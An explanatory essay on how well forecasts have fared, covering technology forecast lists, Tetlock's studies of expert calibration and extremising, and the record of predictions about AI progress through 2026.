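1. Many forecasts are too vague to mark. The 1964 RAND report expected "a central data storage facility with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. That came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. By contrast, anyone can check a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. (It was at about 370.)
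2. Even for a precise forecast, the facts may be hard to find. One report said that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the available sources gave figures for other years.
3. Forecasters rarely said how sure they were.
4. There is usually nothing to compare the results with, such as a poll from the time or a simple extrapolation, so nobody knows how hard the forecasts were.
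5. Forecasters had little reason to aim for accuracy, because nobody planned to check.
6. The studies were not experiments, so they can't show why some forecasts did better than others.
7. The old forecasts may differ too much from the ones that people now want to rely on.

The third obstacle matters most for comparing confident forecasts with hedged ones, and the researchers often made it worse by removing hedges. When a source said that a weapon was possible by 2020 if research went well, Kott and Perconti rewrote the forecast to say that the weapon would be available. They acknowledge that they had to ignore one author's long discussion of his uncertainties. Mullins excluded forecasts that used words such as "perhaps". Karnofsky chose not to have Arb record confidence, because he cared more about whether the writers were right than about how well calibrated they were. As a result, almost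 none of these studies can show directly whether confident forecasters did better than hedged ones.

These lists can show how blanket confidence would have fared. If between 27.5% and 72.5% of the forecasts on a list come true, someone who gave every forecast a 95% chance would get a worse Brier score than someone who gave each one a 50% chance, and so would someone who gave each one a 5% chance. The hit rates for the lists by Kahn and Wiener, Yegge and all three science-fiction writers fall in that range, as does the rate for Mullins's collection.

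There are exceptions for both confident believers and confident doubters. A confident believer would have narrowly beaten the agnostic on the military forecasts. On Luu's marking of Kurzweil, someone 95% sure that each prediction would fail would have scored 0.06, which is excellent. But it is fairly easy to be right when you deny that several dramatic things will all happen by a fixed date. The economist Bryan Caplan, who reports winning all 23 of his settled bets, did so mostly by betting against other people's wild claims.

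The lists consist almost entirely of claims that something would happen, so they can't test denials like Rutherford's or show how often experts were right to call a technology impossible. They also omit important technologies that none of the forecasters foresaw. Philip Tetlock's forecasting experiments avoid most of Muehlhauser's obstacles, but they mainly cover much shorter periods.

### Feasibility, timing and social consequences

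In 2014, before doing his own reviews, Muehlhauser gave his impression of the record in *Futurism's Track Record*. He thought educated opinion almost always underestimated what would become technically possible, and that futurists judged this far better. But he thought futurists were often too optimistic about dates and showed little ability to foresee long-term social consequences or which inventions would sell. He called for a systematic survey to check these impressions, and the later counts partly serve as one.

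These studies give moderate support to his view of feasibility. The military forecasts did well when judged only on whether a working system existed. In Mullins's main analysis of 423 forecasts, 236 of the predicted events had happened by the time of the study, but only 152 had happened close enough to the predicted date. Forecasters were right more often about whether something would happen than about when. No study recorded what other educated people expected at the time, so the claim that futurists predicted better than other educated people remains untested.

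Muehlhauser's impression that forecasters tend to expect events too early looks right, at least for inventions, once we count the predicted events that had not happened. Fye and colleagues and Mullins both found that forecasters were as likely to put an event too late as too early, but a researcher can measure an error in years only if the event has happened. Mullins's calculation therefore leaves out 187 of the 423 predicted events. Many of these were due by 2000, so if they ever happen, the forecasters will have been at least 18 years too early. The 19 expert forecasts that came true did so about six years earlier than the experts had expected, which looks like pessimism, but another 39 had not come true.

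His view of social consequences can be tested on Arb's data, because Arb separated predictions about what technology could do from predictions about how it would affect the economy or culture. All three writers did worse on the effects:

| Writer | Right about the technology | Right about its economic and cultural effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
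| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| All three | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

The gap is real but smaller than "little ability" suggests, except in Heinlein's case. Mullins's results also show that some aspects of society are easier to predict than others. Economic forecasts had the lowest success rate of any subject, at 18%, and population forecasts had the highest, at 41%. Populations change slowly, and many of the people who would be alive in 2000 had already been born when the forecasters wrote.

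The effects of inventions are harder to predict, because they depend on rival inventions and on details that nobody has settled yet. In 1998 Dixon correctly predicted that telephone lines would become cheaper and concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005. He also expected mobile phones to spread, but didn't foresee that people would then have little use for the extra lines. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post gave the example of airships. Long before anyone mass-produced them, writers imagined them capturing cities and sinking navies, but they turned out to be slow, fragile and dangerous to fly in.

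## What forecasting tournaments show about confidence

Almost none of the people whose predictions appear in those lists said how sure they were, so the hit rates can't directly test whether confident predictions were more accurate. In the mid-1980s, the American psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking experts for probabilities. He continued for about twenty years and published the results in a 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*.

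### Hedgehogs and foxes

Tetlock recruited 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. By 2003 they had given him 82,361 forecasts, according to *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007). Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner put the number at about 28,000 in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). The larger figure probably counts each probability separately, since a typical question had three possible answers and the experts gave a probability for each.

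One such question was whether a government would lose strength, keep its position or gain strength at the next election. As Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the expert divided 10 points among the three outcomes. An agnostic would give each outcome an equal share. Tetlock compared this baseline to a chimpanzee throwing darts.

On average the experts only just beat chance, and they did worse than simple rules such as assuming that the recent trend would continue. They were also overconfident. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton), Tetlock says that when experts were 90% sure of something, it happened about 70% of the time. On yes-or-no questions, that record gives a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better), the same as always saying 50%.

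The experts did far better than the undergraduates Tetlock also tested, so some readers went too far in taking the book as proof that expertise is worthless. The economist Bryan Caplan objected in *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert* that the questions were "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps". Tetlock had left out easy questions, and he supplied a fixed set of answers, so a chimp choosing at random couldn't give an absurd one. This is a good objection to the comparison with chance, but it doesn't affect comparisons between experts who faced the same kinds of question.

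Education, years of experience and access to classified information made no clear difference to accuracy, but style of reasoning did. Borrowing terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock called some experts hedgehogs and others foxes. Hedgehogs applied one big idea to many subjects and were far more likely to call an outcome "certain" or "impossible". Foxes drew on many ideas, said "however" a lot and were less sure of themselves. The blog post *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* gives scores from the book on a combined measure of accuracy, on which higher is better:

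| Forecaster | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Chance (the chimpanzee) | −0.01 |
| All experts | 0.00 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Cautious extrapolation of each case's recent trend | 0.035 |
| Statistical models | 0.07 |

The best foxes' forecasts explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes, compared with less than 7% for the worst hedgehogs. That lead was modest, given that the statistical models explained 47%.

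Foxes did better on both calibration and resolution, so making the hedgehogs' probabilities less extreme would not have closed the gap. Hedgehogs did worse in their own specialities than on subjects they knew less well.

Tetlock's comparison can't show that confidence itself made his hedgehogs less accurate, because they were surer than his foxes and also relied on a single theory. Someone who becomes very sure after weighing many separate considerations is not typical of either group, so we can infer little about that person's accuracy from the group averages.

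### Adjusting the scores in the hedgehogs' favour

Tetlock rescored the forecasts in several ways to test the hedgehogs' defences, according to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*. Because hedgehogs made more forecasts of 0% or 100%, he gave extra credit when these were right, but no reasonable bonus made up for the ones that were wrong. He adjusted for the difficulty of the questions and for disputes about what had happened, and the foxes still scored better. He also gave partial credit when experts said that an outcome had almost occurred. This helped the hedgehogs, who had more misses to excuse, but only implausibly generous credit closed the gap.

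Some hedgehogs replied that a few years was too short to test their forecasts, because the trends they saw would prevail in the long run. But most of them had to be wrong about the long run too, because they believed in conflicting trends. They included free-marketeers, socialists, some who predicted environmental collapse, and others who predicted endless growth.

Hedgehogs were also slow to learn from their mistakes. Tetlock used the experts' earlier statements to calculate how much each should change their mind once the outcome was known. When their forecasts failed, foxes made 59% of that change and hedgehogs 19%. When their forecasts came true, foxes made 60% of the calculated change towards greater confidence in their own view, and hedgehogs 80%.

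The hedgehogs' average forecast was about as accurate as the foxes' average, because the hedgehogs' extreme errors in opposite directions cancelled out. According to Collins, the hedgehogs' average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the foxes' average beat only about 70% of individual foxes. Someone can therefore learn a good deal by hearing from hedgehogs on every side, but little by listening to just one.

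Hedgehogs were also harder to confuse. Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up, then had them give probabilities to a long list of detailed scenarios in which it did or didn't. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but they added up to 1.58 on average and to 2.09 among the foxes, who found too many of the scenarios plausible. The foxes' accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level, even after they adjusted their numbers to add up to 1. So an open mind can make a forecaster less accurate when someone supplies enough detailed scenarios.

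### Why a famous hit can be a bad sign

The most attractive defence of hedgehogs is that they foresee the events that everyone else misses. A summary of a talk by Tetlock from the Long Now Foundation (2007) credits them with calling the civil war in Yugoslavia, Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and the collapse of the internet bubble. It also lists what they got wrong, including a global depression, a nuclear attack by a developing country and a Dow Jones index of 36,000. (The index did reach 36,000, in 2021, about two decades after the authors of a well-known book had expected it.)

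Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that correctly predicting an extreme outcome can be evidence of poor judgement. They derived this from a mathematical model. In two laboratory experiments and the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters, they also found that people who had correctly predicted extreme outcomes tended to have worse records overall.

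For example, suppose 100 economists each year estimate the chance of a stock-market crash that year, and a crash comes one year in twenty. Eighty say 5% every time. The other twenty know no more than the eighty, but each of them says 90% in about one year out of four, chosen at random, and 5% in the rest. When a crash comes, about five of these twenty will have said 90%. Newspapers will interview those five, because only they gave a crash a high chance.

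Over the twenty years, each of the five predicts the crash but also raises nearly five false alarms on average. Their average Brier score is about 0.19, while the eighty economists who missed the crash score 0.05 (lower is better). The logarithmic score penalizes the eighty much more for missing the crash, but it still ranks them ahead, with 0.20 against 0.59. Predicting the crash shows that the five make extreme forecasts, and in this example people who do so are worse forecasters.

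The conclusion depends on how many forecasters have real insight. If a fair number of economists could see crashes coming and rarely raised false alarms, most of the people who predicted a crash correctly would belong to that group, and a hit would be good evidence of skill. A reader needs the forecaster's other predictions to tell this situation from one in which few economists have that insight.

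A bold forecaster might accept all this but argue that missing a crash is so harmful that the false alarms are worth it. Gardner and Tetlock call this a value judgement in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011). They are right, but a judgement about what to do doesn't require anyone to inflate the probability. An investor who dreads a crash can buy insurance against a 5% chance of one, but will pay far too much for it if the forecaster has raised the 5% to 90% as a precaution.

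### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock also asked groups of 13 and 34 people for forecasts 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The forecasts covered two slow-changing subjects: which countries would openly declare themselves nuclear powers and carry out a test, and which countries' borders would change through war, negotiation or secession. The last forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). The table gives Brier scores for the 25-year forecasts.

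| Forecaster | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specialists in the subject | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| The base rate, known only afterwards | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| "Nothing will change" | 0.12 | 0.23 |

Specialists on nuclear weapons clearly beat non-specialists. On average, they gave a 72% chance to the cases in which a country acquired nuclear weapons within 25 years and 9% to those in which it did not. Non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. Specialists on borders did slightly worse than non-specialists, giving 37% to changes that happened and 14% to changes that did not.

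The nuclear specialists' confidence was also justified. When they put the chance of a country going nuclear above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. Both groups were well calibrated, so almost all of the specialists' advantage came from resolution. One forecaster's reasoning from 1997 suggests what the specialists knew. The forecaster argued that many states could build a bomb but powerful forces deterred them, and that the places to worry about were South Asia and North Korea. Forecasters in the 1960s had often gone wrong by assuming that every country able to build a bomb would build one.

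This is the best evidence so far that anyone can forecast politics 25 years ahead, but it is thin. Only three countries became nuclear powers (India, Pakistan and North Korea), and only 15 of the forecasters counted as nuclear specialists. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that forecasters had a chance of predicting, and they admit that the period was placid.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The specialists said 11% within 25 years and the others said 18%, though the two groups nearly agreed about the next hundred years (40% and 42%). Nobody used one within the 25 years, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, they would have scored worse than the others on this question, especially under the logarithmic rule. The forecasters could show their skill at judging which countries wanted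 the bomb over dozens of cases, but for nuclear war there was only one outcome to check.

### Forecasters who were not confident enough

Forecasters can hedge too much, even though Tetlock's early results suggest that hedging is safer. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. In internal drafts, the analysts had given each forecast a numerical probability, such as 9 out of 10 for "almost certain". Outside experts later judged whether the predicted events had happened.

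The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.24 for someone who gave the base rate every time. They were also underconfident, because what they called likely happened more often than they said. To correct this, Mandel and Barnes replaced each probability f with

fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ).

The adjustment raises the odds to the power *a*. When *a* is above 1, it leaves 50% unchanged and pushes every other probability towards 0% or 100%. The best fit was *a* = 2.2, which turns 75% into about 92% and 90% into about 99%. The average gap between the forecast probabilities and the observed frequencies fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2.

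Forecasters have good reasons not to apply this correction everywhere. Mandel and Barnes fitted it to the same forecasts they tested it on, and they advise other agencies to study their own records first. They also tried a version that used only the numbers on the analysts' own scale, which turned 90% into 100%. This version did nearly as well on their measure of calibration, but under the logarithmic score, a single event forecast at 100% that didn't happen would bring an infinite penalty.

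Leaving out awkward cases doesn't seem to explain the good results. About a fifth of the numbered forecasts had unclear outcomes, and analysts had not assigned numbers to another group of forecasts because those used words such as "could" or "might". Mandel and Barnes found that including the unclear outcomes raised the Brier score only to 0.090, and including the unnumbered forecasts, counted as 50%, raised it only to 0.097. In a later study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, they examined 2,013 forecasts made in words. These were also accurate and underconfident, and the ease of the topics did not explain the accuracy.

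Mandel and Barnes suggest that accountability explains why these analysts were too cautious when Tetlock's experts were too bold. The analysts had to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical officials, while Tetlock's experts were anonymous. The analysts were also more underconfident on the questions that mattered most to policymakers, as one would expect if they feared being wrong. The type of question may also have contributed, because analysts largely choose what to forecast, whereas Tetlock's experts had to answer whatever he asked.

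### What rounding throws away

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested whether the exact numbers in hedged forecasts carry information by checking whether rounding made the forecasts less accurate. They used data from the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers had set up for a tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The project won the tournament. Friedman and colleagues took 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers on 380 questions and rounded each to the midpoint of a broader category. With two categories, for instance, every forecast above 50% becomes 75%. The table shows how much worse the average Brier score became.

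| Categories | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two ("we judge that it will" or "will not") | 31% | 562% |
| Three (low, moderate or high confidence) | 12% | 236% |
| Seven of equal width | 2% | 40% |

Superforecasters, the project's top 2%, lost so much because their scores were already very good. A forecast of 98% that comes true scores 0.0004, but rounding it to 75% worsens the score to 0.0625.

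Words can lose information in the same way. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean the odds were good.

Rounding the most extreme forecasts, those within about 14 points of 0% or 100%, made superforecasters much less accurate. Across all forecasters, however, it slightly improved the typical Brier score and improved the typical logarithmic score by 7.5%. Many ordinary volunteers were therefore making more extreme forecasts than their knowledge justified, while the people with the best records had good reason to make extreme forecasts. About 70% of superforecasters kept their rank from one year to the next, so their records weren't mainly luck.

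### Why an average can be too timid

The Good Judgment Project won the tournament by averaging many people's forecasts, giving more weight to those with better records, and then pushing the result towards 0 or 1. Forecasters call this last step extremising. It corrects a flaw in averages, though it resembles the hedgehogs' mistake.

Suppose three people estimate the chance that a government will fall this year, which is 50% without further information. One has seen private polling, another knows about a split in the cabinet, and the third knows that the budget is about to fail. Each person's evidence alone justifies 70%, so their average is also 70%, but someone who knew all three facts would be much more confident. A probability of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, so each fact multiplies the original even odds by 7/3. If the facts are independent, the three together give odds of (7/3)³, or about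 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93%.

The average is too close to 50% because each person hedges for not knowing what the other two know. Raising the odds to the third power, using the formula that Mandel and Barnes applied to the Canadian forecasts, gives the right answer here. But if all three people had read the same poll, 70% would already be correct, and extremising would make the forecast overconfident. Most real groups fall between these two cases.

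Jonathan Baron and colleagues gave a further reason why averaged forecasts tend to be too moderate in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014). People make random errors, and near the end of the scale there is more room to err towards the middle. Someone who should say 97% can overshoot by at most three points but can undershoot by many more, so the average of many such forecasts is too low.

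Extremising also needs the right starting point. Suppose the base rate gave the government a 10% chance of falling, and each of the three people, after looking at the evidence, now says 30%. All three have found reasons to raise the estimate, and combining their evidence gives about 86%. Pushing 30% away from 50% instead gives 7%, which is badly wrong. Nobody can be sure which way to push a forecast when the event has no agreed base rate.

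The long-range forecasts suggest another limit on extremising. Tetlock and colleagues compared plain averaging with a method that starts from the base rate and tries to combine what different people know. With enough forecasters, this method did best at 5 and 10 years, but plain averaging was slightly better at 25 years. They explain that specialised knowledge still helps over a decade, whereas disagreements about the distant future are mostly random error. Averaging removes such error, but extremising doesn't help when forecasters have no separate knowledge to combine.

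### The questions that tournaments leave out

Nearly all of this evidence concerns politics and economics over short periods. The forecasts in Friedman and colleagues' data came, on average, 76 days before the question closed. In Tetlock's original study, according to Muehlhauser, "long-term" usually meant three to five years. The questions covered topics such as legislative majorities, economic growth and defence spending. Forecasters can take base rates from the long histories of these topics, and they work from a short list of possible answers that someone else has written.

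A person asking what a new technology will do usually has neither. Even the 25-year questions about nuclear weapons were about who would acquire a device that had existed since 1945. The organizers of a tournament in 1935 could not have included such a question, because nobody would have known to ask it. The superforecasters' skill may carry over to new technologies, but their results on elections and wars can't establish that it does. Their record on AI is a more direct test.

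## How forecasts about AI itself have fared

People have forecast AI progress for almost seventy years and have been badly wrong in both directions. Several of the field's founders expected machines to match people by the 1980s or 1990s. In the 2020s, most forecasters, including superforecasters, expected AI to improve much more slowly than it did.

### The optimists of the 1950s and 1960s

Muehlhauser (2016) traced the best-known early predictions to their original sources and found that people often exaggerate them. Herbert Simon, an American AI pioneer who later won the Nobel prize in economics, was about as bold as his reputation. In a 1957 talk he said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. It took forty. In 1960 he wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". (People usually date this sentence to 1965,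 when he reprinted it in a book.)

Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level intelligence, because Simon expected in the same passage that people would keep an advantage in some physical work, some problem solving and face-to-face service. But Simon was explaining there which jobs employers would find worth automating, and his claim about what machines would be technically able to do has no exceptions.

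The British mathematician I. J. Good made a more careful, hedged forecast, although people often group it with Simon's. In 1965 he called it "more probable than not" that someone would build, in the twentieth century, an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed every human intellectual activity. He was less cautious about dates, and the two ranges he gave were both too early and too narrow. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which put it between 1972 and 1989. By 1970 he expected the ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years.

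In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor was fit to roam the moon, so the quotation is too doubtful to score as a forecast. But Minsky himself had written in 1967 that he was "convinced" that within a generation few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines.

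| Forecast | Probability | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simon, 1957: computer chess champion within ten years | 95% | 0.90 |
| Simon, 1960: machines can do any human work within twenty years | 95% | 0.90 |
| Minsky, 1961: machines "may" surpass us in our lifetime | 37% | 0.14 |
| Good, 1965: ultraintelligent machine by 2000 | 60% | 0.36 |
| Minsky, 1967: few parts of the intellect beyond machines within a generation | 95% | 0.90 |

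The probabilities are interpretations of each forecast's wording. The table counts a generation as thirty years and "our lifetime" as Minsky's, which ended in 2016.

These men were not typical of their field. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, only 27% expected adult human-level machines within twenty years, while 42% thought they would take more than fifty. Muehlhauser suggests that researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it, so published predictions make the field look more optimistic than it was.

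### Dreyfus and other doubters

The most substantial early critic was Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who wrote the report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for RAND in 1965. He argued that the programs of the time followed explicit rules, while people recognise patterns and cope with ambiguity without them, so success on simple problems did not assure success on harder ones. Muehlhauser expected the report to be poor but found its criticisms largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He admits that he might not have seen this in 1965.

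Dreyfus's wording was less accurate than his argument. He often wrote that some task was impossible for a "digital computer", although elsewhere in his report he explains that he meant one programmed with the methods of the day. Read literally, the claim is wrong, since digital computers now translate languages and recognise faces. Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power was likewise sound only for the method known at the time.

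Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made a better forecast than either Dreyfus or Simon. At a 1961 panel he said that pattern recognition and translation "may require a different type of computer", one in which no single component had an easily described job. This fairly describes a modern neural network, though such networks run on digital chips. Two years later he wrote that he did not expect spectacular results from simulated nerve cells within a decade or two unless there was a breakthrough in understanding the brain. Such results took about fifty years. Shannon gave no probabilities, but he treated whether something was possible and how soon it would happen as separate questions.

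By the mid-1970s most AI researchers had learned to avoid predictions like Simon's. A later search for published forecasts of human-level AI found only three from 1971 to 1992. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial programs, and at its height, in 1984, senior researchers held a panel to warn that inflated expectations could bring an "AI winter". Many people concluded from this history that AI forecasts are usually too optimistic, but applying that lesson in 2022 would have made their forecasts less accurate.

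### An error about experts

For several years, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) was the main statistical evidence about AI forecasts. It examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and reported that experts' predictions were "indistinguishable" from those of non-experts. About a third of each group predicted that it would arrive 16 to 25 years after the forecast, as did many forecasters whose dates had already passed.

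The finding about experts came from a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority rather than on a model or an argument, so Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good appeared as both experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title and noted that Grace could find the mistake only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

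Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups did differ, and people trying to build general AI were the most optimistic. They may have chosen the work because they were already optimistic, or they may have learned something from it that made them so. We can't tell which from the data, because most of the predicted dates were still in the future. Even after the correction, experts' dates were often fifty years apart, so many of those experts must be badly wrong whatever happens.

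### The mathematics Olympiad and the 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were superforecasters and others were specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025.

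One question was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the domain experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table shows the chance each group gave to the actual result, both for this question and for three tests of language models: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

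| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Brier score, superforecasters | Brier score, domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 0.82 | 0.58 |

A forecaster who gave every outcome a 50% chance would have scored 0.25 on each. On the logarithmic score, where lower is better, the superforecasters scored 3.8 on the Olympiad result and the experts 2.5, compared with 0.7 for a 50% forecast.

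The superforecasters' figure of 2.3% was a confident forecast, though it can look like modesty about what AI will do. It implied a 97.7% chance that AI would not win the gold medal by then, so someone who believed it should have been willing to risk $42 to win $1 by betting against the AI. The superforecasters were as sure as Simon sounded when he predicted a computer chess champion, and their Brier score is about as bad as his.

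These scores are a little harsh, because the results set the thresholds. Someone who spreads probability over many possible dates will sometimes have given the true date a low chance. But a calibrated forecaster should see a date so early that it had only a 2.3% chance about once in 43 questions. The same rapid improvement in language models also lies behind all four results. They are strong evidence that the superforecasters misjudged that improvement, but much weaker evidence about how well they would forecast an unrelated technology.

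Answering 50% to all 38 questions would have done badly on the many about unlikely events that did not happen. Suppose a forecaster gives 2.3% to ten events and one of them occurs. The average Brier score is 0.10, far better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. About one in four events would have to occur for the two scores to be equal. The superforecasters tended to doubt dramatic change, which made their forecasts accurate on most subjects but not on AI.

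Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate across all the tournament's resolved questions. The experts were more optimistic, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. For example, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million tonnes and the median expert 0.60 million.

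Most individuals in both groups were less accurate than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat trend extrapolation. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. The results showed no link between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about the risk of human extinction.

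### Mathematics in 2026

A December 2024 survey asked more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium problem (one of seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize). The median answer was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

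In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala used another Millennium problem, the Riemann hypothesis, as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could date, because progress depended on insight rather than a known amount of work. The survey suggests they were right that forecasters cannot predict when such breakthroughs will come. But that is no reason to think a breakthrough is thirty years away, which is the mistake Muehlhauser found in scientists' denials.

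A median date doesn't show how confident a forecaster was. Suppose a researcher gave an even chance of a solution by 2054 and assumed the same chance each year while the problem remained open. That implies a probability of only about 4% by September 2026, for a Brier score of 0.92 if the solution is confirmed. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, had argued in early 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, but he gave such a breakthrough a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He calls that 7% forecast "woefully off", and it scores 0.86 if the solution is confirmed.

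Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict such results, in July 2025. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit for the prediction, but one correct forecast is little evidence of skill.

Todd compared many other forecasts with 18 months of progress. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard math problems with known answers. That was higher than most forecasts from the same panel, but the best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He forecast 23% on a competitive programming test by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% a year earlier. His forecast was better for the length of software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Most forecasters expected three hours by the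 end of 2026, but AI reached that in April. Todd had forecast six hours, which looked about right by October.

Todd judges that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts did better, and that only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Advances the leaders promised within six months usually took six to eighteen months. Todd was grading forecasts from his own side of a dispute, and he chose which forecasts to include. However, the test scores do not depend on his views, and he reports his own misses prominently.

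He gives two reasons for underestimating progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he did not know whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. That hedge was reasonable, since progress could have slowed. He also misread how scores grow. If a score doubles at regular intervals, it takes as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, so a test on which AI barely scores may be only a few doublings from being easy.

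### Daniel Kokotajlo's two scenarios

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story about AI. He later worked at OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Collier (2026) went through the essay with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

Much of Kokotajlo's forecast came true. He expected chatbots to attract hype and large revenues by 2023. For 2025 he wrote that "making models bigger is not what's cool anymore" and that developers would instead let models work for longer and organise them into "bureaucracies", groups in which one model checks another's work. The agents that companies now sell work in a similar way. He expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots by 2026, and the true number is in the billions.

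He predicted a flood of AI propaganda that would split Americans into separate online worlds, each with its own technology, but this has not happened on anything like that scale. He also wrongly expected the shortage of advanced chips to ease in 2024. He was right that agents would arrive around 2025, but he expected developers to train language models on games such as Diplomacy, and they used mathematics, coding and web research instead.

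For each year, he asked what the obvious next step would be with the technology available by then. He did not claim to be sure of every detail, and he says he was lucky with some of the dates. The essay is famous because its predictions did well, so its success can't show how often this method works.

The second scenario is a fairer test, because it drew wide attention before anyone knew how it would turn out. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described AI that automates its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Many readers took this as a flat prediction. The authors later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and their medians were somewhat later.

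Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's numbers with events and put real progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, a change that the scenario placed a year after its start would take about eighteen months. The parts differed widely:

- On a test of fixing software bugs, the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached only 74.5%.
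- OpenAI's annualised revenue (its current rate of sales, scaled up to a year) was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion around October 2025, about four months late.
- AI was speeding up AI research less than predicted, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much it was doing so at the start.

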